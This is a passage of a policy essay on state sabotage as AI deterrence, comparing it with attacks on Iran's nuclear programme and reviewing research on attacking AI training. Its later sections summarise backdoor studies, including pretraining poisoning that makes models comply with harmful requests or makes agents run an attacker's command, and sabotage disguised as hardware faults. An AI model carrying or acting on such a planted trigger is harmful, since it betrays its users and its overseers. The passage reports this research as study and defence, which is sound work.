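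The reaction to the CNAS report showed that norms are still far from allowing strikes on data centres. Jacob Stokes's report recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and lists military strikes on data centres among the options. Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, according to Developpez.com's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama*. Even so, William Hartung, an American arms analyst, said it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres because of how China might one day use them. His remarks appear in 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), a Chinese article that describes the data centres as civilian infrastructure and says that competition in technology is no reason for war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research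 Institute, responded in 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), whose headline attributes the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

These commentators were reacting to a think tank within days, and Chinese officials may reason differently in private. But none of the commentators took the proposal as a warning of attacks that China could avoid by showing restraint, and MAIM depends on the target taking it that way.

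Chinese leaders' beliefs about superintelligence affect how easily China can be deterred and how well it can deter American developers. Mazarr says that most reports on official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, with no approaching moment of defeat, in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Delaney finds that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in the United States that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. CNAS thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but may never dominate it. If these accounts are accurate, China is less likely to race and easier to deter. It is also less likely to attack an American project, so American developers have less to fear.

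States' willingness to risk war over AI could change quickly. Rendall and colleagues think a state would be most likely to risk war if it could see that its rival's leading AI systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that Russia, whose AI industry is weak, might turn to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these doubts combine. Let $d$ be the probability that the rival detects a project in time, $w$ the probability that it is willing to attack, and $s$ the probability that the attack succeeds. If the three are independent, the chance that the rival stops the project is

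$$q = d \times w \times s.$$

Let the status quo be worth 0 to the state that is thinking of racing. Finishing the project would bring a gain $G$, and a successful attack would bring a loss $L$. A state that cares only about the average outcome holds back only if

$$(1-q)G < qL, \quad \text{which means} \quad q > \frac{G}{G+L}.$$

Suppose $G$ is 100. If the state loses only the money and effort it has put in, $L$ might be 10, and $q$ must exceed 0.91. If the attacker also does wider damage, $L$ might be 100, and $q$ must exceed 0.5.

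The first case resembles an objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), RAND's first response to MAIM. The objection is that a state loses its project whether it holds back or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. To make trying clearly worse than holding back, the attacker has to threaten more than the project. That turns deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers more likely to escalate.

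Now let $d$ be 0.6, $w$ 0.5 and $s$ 0.8. Each probability is at least one half, but their product, $q$, is only 0.24, and the state races in both cases. The loss would have to exceed about 317, more than three times the prize, to make the state hold back. For $q$ to reach 0.91 with three equal probabilities, each would have to be about 0.97.

The rival has its own calculation to make. Let $D$ be the harm that a successful attack would avert and $C$ the expected cost of retaliation. The rival attacks only if

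$$s \times D > C.$$

If $D$ is 100 and $s$ is still 0.8, the rival attacks when $C$ is below 80. Suppose the harm from a nuclear war would be 10,000. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of starting one, $C$ is 100 and the rival does nothing. If the chance is 0.5 per cent, $C$ is 50 and the rival attacks. Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that finely, so the developer can't know $w$ with any confidence, and the rival may not know $w$ either until it has to decide.

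The developer can also change these values. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative American strategy of promising massive retaliation, hardening the data centres and concealing progress. The promise raises $C$ and so lowers $w$, hardening lowers $s$, and concealment lowers $d$. They consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines.

Delaney has made a similar calculation with real estimates instead of invented numbers. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will take action that delays American development by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. This is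 close to 0.24 only by coincidence, because the two calculations measure different things. Both numbers are low because several things have to go right and none of them is close to certain.

Multiplying the three probabilities may make $q$ too low, because they could rise together. A frightened rival will probably watch more closely, prepare better attacks and be readier to use them. If the three were as closely linked as possible, $q$ would equal the smallest of them, 0.5. Repeated attacks could raise $s$ towards 1, but $q$ would still not exceed $d \times w$, or 0.3, unless the rival also became more willing to act or better informed.

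Other factors that the model omits make deterrence harder. The model gives restraint a value of 0, but a state that expects its rival to race anyway loses something by holding back. If that loss is 50 and $L$ is 100, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The model also assumes that an attack either stops the project permanently or fails completely, but the most likely result is a delay.

The most important omission, the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, instead makes deterrence easier. Suppose that a finished superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of escaping its owner's control, causing a loss of 300. Finishing is then worth $0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 300 = 20$, and with $L$ at 100 the threshold falls to 0.17. The same weak threat, with $q$ at 0.24, is now enough. A leader who doubts that the project is safe therefore needs little more discouragement, while one who is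 sure of controlling it may ignore quite a serious threat. Abecassis adds that leaders are often risk-averse, and might refuse a gamble with a good average payoff if it carried a high chance of losing a huge investment.

### Secrecy against signalling

The developer acts on its own estimate of $q$ rather than its true value, and secret sabotage does little to raise that estimate if the engineers blame their own code. The rival could explain afterwards what it had done, but this would help the developer fix the weakness and make the next attack less likely to succeed.

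Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't require attribution. They also argue that when talks have failed, a state can use early acts of sabotage to signal that its rival has crossed a line. These replies are hard to reconcile, because sabotage works as a signal only if the victim recognises it as sabotage, has a good idea who did it and can work out which of its own activities provoked it. Covert sabotage is designed to prevent at least the first two.

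Delaney's idea of announcing a backdoor would partly solve this problem, since the rival could make the claim without revealing where to look. But a state that had not planted a backdoor could make the same claim, and developers would soon learn to discount it. An open cyberattack is more convincing but invites retaliation. Even then, Wildeford and Delaney warn, the victim may retaliate against the wrong country, because AI could imitate another state's coding style and methods.

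Developers face a similar conflict. A developer that fears attack has good reason to hide its progress, and Arnold expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. A rival that discovers such a lie will have trouble believing a state that later says it has given in to the threat and stopped the dangerous work. Even if the statement is true, the state might be unable to prove it.

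### Whether the threat speeds up the race

A developer that expects sabotage could hurry to finish before its rival notices. In the worked example, moving quickly and quietly enough to halve $d$ to 0.3 would cut $q$ to 0.12. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think this gives the leader a kind of veto, because a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack. Each side would then watch the other with something close to paranoia, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how this could end in violence, because if each side believes the other will attack once it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

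Root's RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), models the race as a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest, a prisoner's dilemma played once, both countries would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated play is somewhat surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. Root's results support Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that states will sabotage one another, but give little reason to expect the sabotage to keep the peace.

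Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which human players, too, sometimes use military force to stop the leading government when they think their own is falling behind. Players risk nothing by attacking, so the game probably exaggerates how often real governments would do it, but the link between fear of losing and attack is plausible.

MAIM depends on leaders understanding how much a rival's superintelligence could harm them, but that understanding might also lead them to war. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees this dilemma in a RAND study of preventive war by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Teaching policymakers about powerful AI may make an attack more likely, but keeping them uninformed is hard to defend. According to RAND's summary of the study, uncertainty could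 make the pressure to act early especially strong, or it could discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger they can't measure.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are really objecting to the race for superintelligence, which would be volatile with or without MAIM. They expect a clear escalation ladder to slow a determined racer and give it chances to stop. This is persuasive if the alternative is a race in which states attack one another without warning or rules, but RAND's researchers have a different alternative in mind.

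Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also keep up in AI, improve its intelligence on foreign projects, and disperse, conceal and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter new weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable.

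The disagreement depends on how superintelligence would arrive. Mazarr expects a long series of small advances, uneven across fields and slow to turn into power, because someone still has to test each discovery and manufacture each weapon. Promises and sturdy infrastructure could then be enough, since no single month would be decisive. If an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into permanent dominance, a promise not to attack would be hardest to keep just when it mattered most. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold would change his assessment. The unreleased models that Axios described mean that the rest of the world would learn of such a threshold later than the developer, though the models don't prove that one exists.

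## The sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear programme

Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a model for covert sabotage, began a long campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. Since the late 2000s, Iran's enemies have tried nearly every step on MAIM's escalation ladder, from the worm to explosions, killings, air strikes and a war. No other strategic programme has such a long record of preventive attacks.

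Most of the attacks targeted uranium enrichment. Only about 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise that share to a few per cent for a power station or about 90 per cent for a bomb. Iran's leaders insist that the programme is peaceful. Western governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, say Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003 (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny*).

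### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet interfered with the equipment that controlled centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and hid this from the operators. Most experts think the United States and Israel built it, though neither government has admitted this.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses IAEA reports to estimate the damage. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Up to 10 per cent of these machines normally failed each year, so Stuxnet may have broken about as many in a few months as usually failed in a year. USIP's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* mentions manufacturing and assembly faults as another possible explanation, so Stuxnet may not have caused all the failures.

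The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months. Albright and colleagues suspect that the operators hurried to replace broken machines in the sections that were already enriching. Output was still far below what the centrifuges could in theory produce, so Iran may have missed its own targets. Their follow-up report of February 2011, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, concluded that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion and used up spare centrifuges, but hadn't delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium.

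American officials judged the sabotage more effective. In 2012 the New York Times reported that the Obama administration estimated the delay at 18 months to two years. Both assessments could be right, since a plant can grow more slowly than planned while still producing more each month. But the administration's estimate depends on a guess about how fast Iran would otherwise have expanded.

A Belarusian antivirus company discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread to computers far from Natanz. That November, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that enemy software had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. Iran now knew that someone was sabotaging its programme, but it kept expanding it, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice the earlier peak at Natanz.

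In 2015 Iran agreed to take about two-thirds of its centrifuges out of service and give up nearly all its enriched uranium, in return for relief from sanctions. The sabotage may have given negotiators more time, but the agreement took more than ten times as many centrifuges out of service as Stuxnet had.

### Killings and explosions

Between 2010 and 2012, attackers killed four scientists connected with the programme. In November 2020 they killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the head of the former weapons programme. Iran blamed Israel. Outsiders can't easily tell how much these deaths slowed the work, because they don't know how many other people had the same skills.

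In *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*, the journalist Kim Zetter describes an explosion and fire in July 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. In April 2021 another explosion caused a blackout at Natanz and damaged centrifuges there.

Within a week of the April explosion, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far above its previous maximum of 20, and its president called this a reply to the sabotage. Iran's expansion also had earlier causes. The United States had abandoned the 2015 agreement in 2018, and Iran had been exceeding the agreement's limits since 2019. But the sabotage, which was meant to slow enrichment, seems at least to have hastened the move to 60 per cent, and the uranium enriched to that level later became a main reason for bombing Iran.

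### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one inside a mountain at Fordow. The attacks also hit Isfahan, where Iran kept much of its enriched uranium. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, though the IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme.

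Estimates of the delay varied widely. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. An early assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that it was probably one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

One reason for the disagreement is that rebuilding the plants and making a bomb are different tasks, and the second depends on uranium that inspectors have not seen since the bombing. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent when the attack began, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Enriching uranium to 60 per cent takes nearly all the work needed to reach 90 per cent. Natural uranium contains 993 other atoms for every 7 of uranium-235. At 60 per cent fewer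 than 5 of those others are left, and at 90 per cent fewer than 1. If Iran still has the stockpile, it needs only a small plant to enrich it to 90 per cent and does not have to rebuild the large ones it has lost.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign ended. Trump announced several aims, including ensuring that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan 2026, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*). The two sides reached a preliminary peace deal in June, but fighting resumed, and in October American officials were still setting out terms for ending the war.

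In *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, Jakes (2026) reported in August that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but hadn't stopped it. The IAEA estimated that a few weeks of processing could turn the stockpile into enough material for nine or ten bombs. Building a usable weapon would take longer, though experts quoted in the Hebrew edition of Ynet, an Israeli news site, thought Iran could produce one in less than a year.

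These estimates are less reliable than those made before the bombing, because inspectors now know much less. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a further enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) reports alarm about another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike.

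### Whether Iran became more cautious

The threat of attack may have deterred Iran from building a nuclear weapon. Iran has had enough 60 per cent enriched uranium for a bomb for several years and, as far as outsiders know, has never built one. It also ended its organised weapons programme in 2003, the year the United States invaded Iraq. But that was years before Stuxnet, so if Iran acted out of fear, it feared invasion rather than sabotage. And while it held back from building a weapon, Iran kept enriching more uranium to just below weapons grade. An AI developer under MAIM could similarly automate more and more of its research while stopping just short of a full intelligence recursion.

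The bombing may have weakened any restraint Iran had. Its enemies attacked even though inspectors had found no sign that it had resumed organised weapons work, so its leaders have reason to think that stopping short of a bomb will not protect them. They may also struggle to see what would satisfy Washington. In October 2026 Vice President Vance told Reuters that Iran had to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity, but did not make clear what that meant. A month later Trump was ruling out the need for any nuclear deal, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Cannot Verify Iran's Underground Nuclear Plant* (2026).

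The campaign has so far done little to compel Iran to make concessions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes a July American assessment that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's terms. By September, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026), American assessments suggested that Tehran believed it now better understood its own military strengths and the limits of American pressure. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that Iran's security chief still refuses to send the enriched uranium abroad. These reports concern what Iran will concede in negotiations, and don't show that it has decided to build a bomb.

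The attacks also badly damaged inspections, which states are supposed to obtain under MAIM by threatening sabotage. Until June 2025, inspectors could visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites, even though Iran was under threat of attack. After it was attacked, Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran won't discuss restoring access while Trump threatens its nuclear facilities. Inspectors have still visited other sites, including the Bushehr power station in September 2026.

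Iran has also told the IAEA that it worries about leaks, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Iran may have other motives for secrecy, but an inspector's report can help an enemy choose targets. A government would have the same worry about letting foreign inspectors into its data centres.

### The argument over Osirak

Supporters of preventive attacks often cite Israel's strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Eight Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before it had begun operating. Israel had already tried sabotage, including an explosion in France that damaged parts meant for the reactor.

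The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak estimated that the strike delayed Iraq's nuclear programme by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, thought the delay was just long enough to keep Iraq from having a bomb during the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections stopped it from getting one.

Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* disputes this. The reactor was poor at making plutonium, the other material used in bombs. Estimates of its annual output ranged from the CIA's 1 kilogram to Israel's 8, and even a sophisticated bomb needs about 5. French technicians working there would probably have noticed any diversion, and France could then have cut off the fuel. After the strike, Saddam Hussein brought his leading nuclear physicist back from prison, and the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million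 to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It was also now hidden from inspectors.

Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's defence of the strike the best argued. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor forced Iraq to enrich uranium instead, which it had not mastered by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak*, agrees that this route was slower and harder. But she finds that the strike triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, and that Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear capability a decade later. Reiter traces Iraq's interest in a bomb to 1971, and quotes Saddam in 1975 calling the purchase of the reactor a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

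They therefore disagree about when Iraq began seeking a bomb, but agree that it tried harder after the strike. How much time Israel gained depends on whether inspectors and the French would have stopped Iraq from using the reactor anyway, and Reiter makes a good case that they would have. A much larger war finally stopped Iraq. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* suggests that without that war, Iraq's programme might have produced the deterrent that Israel had tried to prevent.

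*Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 International Security policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that an attack's effect depends on how advanced the programme is. A state that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much. Syria, for example, never rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. A state with an advanced programme can rebuild faster, and some of its powerful people have a stake in doing so. She named Iran as a country that an attack might push towards a bomb. Her hypothesis rests on very few cases, but if it holds for AI, the United States and China would be among the countries most likely to respond to an attack by putting more effort into AI.

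### From centrifuges to chips

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking them as a scarce and dangerous input. For sabotage, chips are more like centrifuges, because both do the processing and can be reused. A finished model's weights are more like the enriched uranium, since they store the results of that processing and can survive the loss of the facility that produced them. Weights are much easier to save, because a developer can keep copies in several places, while Iran can't duplicate its 440 kilograms of enriched uranium. The developer would still need many chips to run the model.

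Chips are harder to replace than centrifuges, which makes AI more vulnerable in one respect. Iran builds its own centrifuges, so it could make up for the losses at Natanz quickly. Neither the United States nor China can make the most advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers, so a country that lost several large data centres might wait a long time to replace them. In both fields, know-how is harder to destroy than equipment. AI expertise is spread among thousands of people at competing companies, and many of their methods are public.

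The number of AI companies is another problem for an attacker. Iran has a single state programme with a few main sites, and its enemies have had many years to study it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several corporate projects aiming at superintelligence. Sabotaging one might put another company in the same country ahead, and attacking all of them secretly would be difficult.

Attacking Iran also carried risks that would be far greater against a nuclear power. Iran could still retaliate, including against data centres in the Gulf, and its position on the Strait of Hormuz gave it further leverage. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three limited attacks on nuclear infrastructure before 2011, in occupied Norway, Iraq and Syria, none of them against a country with nuclear weapons.

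A short delay could matter more in AI, however. A six-month delay makes little difference to a nuclear programme that has lasted for decades, but an AI developer could lose its lead in that time. An attack no more successful than Stuxnet might then be worthwhile, provided the victim didn't recover the lead or retaliate in kind.

Preventive attacks have delayed Iran's nuclear programme, but there is little sign that they have deterred Iran. It kept rebuilding, so its enemies had to attack again, and they eventually moved from cyberattacks to bombing. If governments enforced MAIM in the same way, covert sabotage might postpone air strikes on data centres but not remove the need for them.

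## Attacks on training data and training runs

MAIM relies mainly on covert sabotage, but no state is publicly known to have sabotaged an AI model the way Stuxnet sabotaged Iran's centrifuges. Evidence about such attacks comes from experiments on small models and from companies' records of how large training runs go wrong without sabotage.

### The 250-document experiment

Tampering with training data is called data poisoning. An attacker may not need access to the developer's computers, because developers collect much of their text from the public web. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 per cent. If so, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more of it.

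Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (also called weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three times, for a total of 72 models.

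The poison was meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase, and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of more than 50 meant the writing had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

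Souly and colleagues also ran smaller experiments with other behaviours, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. In one experiment, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, a trigger made models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Meta model with 2 trillion parameters, about 150 times as many as the largest model in the experiment. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.

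The more serious limitation for MAIM is that the backdoor left the model's general ability intact, as intended. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would gain little from making it produce nonsense in response to a secret phrase, unless the state could get that phrase into the model's input at a critical moment.

### Making the whole model worse

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, examined the kind of damage that would hold a rival back. They trained models on partly corrupted text and compared each with a clean twin. If $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the text and $\Delta$ is the proportional rise in the model's perplexity on clean text, their results roughly fit

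$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A higher $\Delta$ means a model that is worse at predicting ordinary language.

Suppose $C$ is 1, $a$ is 0.5 and the formula still holds for very small shares. The 0.00016 per cent that planted a backdoor would then raise perplexity by only about 0.13 per cent. If $a$ were 1, the rise would be 0.00016 per cent. These values are invented, but they show why 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor while doing almost no general damage. Halder and colleagues were looking for general damage, so they used larger shares of poison than the backdoor studies. A cleverly designed poison might do more harm than the random corruption they used, but the attacker would probably still need to get a lot of text into the training data.

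### From the web to a finished model

Text planted on the web has to pass through several stages before a model learns from it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the text that outsiders post on other people's web pages is lost at each stage. They detected comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled. About 72 per cent of simulated insertions survived when software extracted the plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 per cent, so an attacker who wanted 250 documents in the final data would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. A state could manage that, but Graf and colleagues tested only one openly published set of filters, and the leading developers keep theirs private.

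They also trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. When this text made up 0.1 per cent of the data, the largest model, before instruction training, preferred the favoured company 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. Ordinary instruction training reduced the gap from 19 percentage points to fewer than 3. Larger models lost more of the bias than smaller ones.

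*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, found the opposite effect of size. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that carry out commands on a computer. They poisoned the pretraining data to make an agent run an attacker's command when it met a trigger, and the backdoor survived later training on entirely clean data. When the trigger was likely to occur in the victim's own requests, the largest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93 per cent of prompts, compared with 13 per cent for the smallest. When the attacker had to insert an unusual trigger, the rate for the largest agent was about 10 per cent.

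The two results may differ because instruction training exercises only one of the behaviours. The model repeatedly practises answering ordinary questions, which could remove a crude preference for one company. The training data doesn't contain the hidden trigger, so the model has no chance to unlearn its response to it.

Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text, or roughly 500,000 documents, far more than the gibberish attack needed. With 2,500 documents, the unusual trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. The famous figure of 250 documents may therefore be too low for some backdoors a state might want. But the poisoned models scored within a point of clean ones on standard tests of general ability, so a developer who relied on such tests would have had no warning.

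### Filtering, provenance and retraining

Filters work best on poisoned data that looks unusual. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that suppressed many kinds of attack while keeping more of the clean data than some competing methods. It is less effective against attackers who adapt to it, and it discards some harmless material. Poisoned data that reads like normal text is harder to catch. In a test reported in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones. Most of the filters they tried found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

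Some developers use AI to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims.

Checking a text's provenance, meaning where it came from, does not require the developer to recognise poisoned text. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what has been added. They tested neither idea. With either method, the developer would lose some useful text and still miss a poisoner who owned a respectable-looking website.

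Later training can remove some backdoors. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text slowly weakened the ones they had planted. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests a more aggressive method, in which the developer plants a harmless backdoor to displace the unknown one and then trains the model to forget the harmless one. The first step erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors across 115 experiments, and the second removed almost all the rest. When a model had up to four backdoors, the first step erased only about 36 per cent. The experiments used backdoors planted late in training, and backdoors learned from the original web text may be harder to remove.

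A developer can also stop a backdoor from doing harm without removing it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before they run, since even a well-hidden backdoor eventually has to act through a command the agent issues. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored", because the defender can inspect both the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poison.

### How training runs survive faults

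A saboteur with access to the developer's systems could attack the computation instead of the data. In large training runs, thousands of chips usually each process part of the data, pool their results and update the weights together, so a single failed chip can halt all of them. Operators therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume. After a failure, they replace the faulty machine and continue from the latest checkpoint.

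AI developers often have to recover from interruptions to training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of an earlier generation of models, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about 78 per cent of them because of confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

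*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of GPUs in Meta's run as 16,384. It also reports that 97 per cent of the time in a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was useful. ByteDance can save a checkpoint after every training step, which slows training by less than 1 per cent, and it keeps tested spare machines ready. Meta has since reached 95 to 97 per cent useful time on about 32,000 GPUs, according to Salpekar and colleagues.

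Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. If a failure occurs every $f$ minutes on average and each one stalls training for $r$ minutes, the useful share of the time is roughly

$$1 - \frac{r}{f}.$$

Salpekar and colleagues put $f$ at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. With Meta's older method $r$ was 10 minutes, so only 44 per cent of the time was useful. Meta then divided the cluster into groups of several thousand GPUs, so that only the group with the fault restarts while the others continue. That cut $r$ to 3 minutes, which raises the useful share of time to 83 per cent by the formula and 80 per cent by Meta's own report.

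The same calculation gives a rough estimate of what sabotage could achieve. If sabotage doubled the failure rate, $f$ would fall to 9 minutes. The older method would make no progress, because the next failure would arrive before the cluster had recovered from the last. The new method would still do useful work two-thirds of the time, and a run that should have taken 100 days would take about 125. The saboteur would have to cause about 80 extra failures a day without prompting an investigation. The resulting delay of about 25 days would be well short of six months, Delaney's minimum for a successful sabotage campaign.

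Meta built its redesign to cope with worn-out memory chips and buggy software, but it would also protect against a good deal of sabotage. Checkpoints are little use, however, if the whole site is lost and no other cluster is free, and a checkpoint saved after a model has learned from poisoned data retains the effects of that data.

### Silent hardware errors

Most faults are easy to notice because they stop the training run. Silent data corruption occurs when a defective chip produces a wrong result without raising an error. Because the chips combine their results, one wrong result can spread to the whole model. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of its Llama 3 interruptions to silent data corruption, and that Google expected it to occur every week or two while training its Gemini models.

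Some of these errors make training visibly unstable, but others are harder to spot. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that a model's training loss, the error score that operators watch most closely, could stay about the same while the weights drifted away from their correct values. The altered weights aren't necessarily worse, but operators can't rule out interference just because the loss curve looks healthy.

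Finding the cause of a fault can take far longer than restarting the run. On Meta's 32,000-GPU run, numerical faults, including silent errors, caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault affected 32 of 2 trillion parameters. Wan and colleagues describe more than eight hours of testing to find the GPUs behind one silent error at ByteDance.

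Sabotage could pass for faults like these, especially since ByteDance's system generally removes a group of suspect machines quickly rather than finding the exact cause. But if the sabotage affects only those machines, removing them ends it. If it kept returning on healthy replacements, it would no longer look like a hardware defect. The most worrying possibility is a small, steady corruption that never triggers an alarm, and there is little public evidence on how much that could harm a large model.

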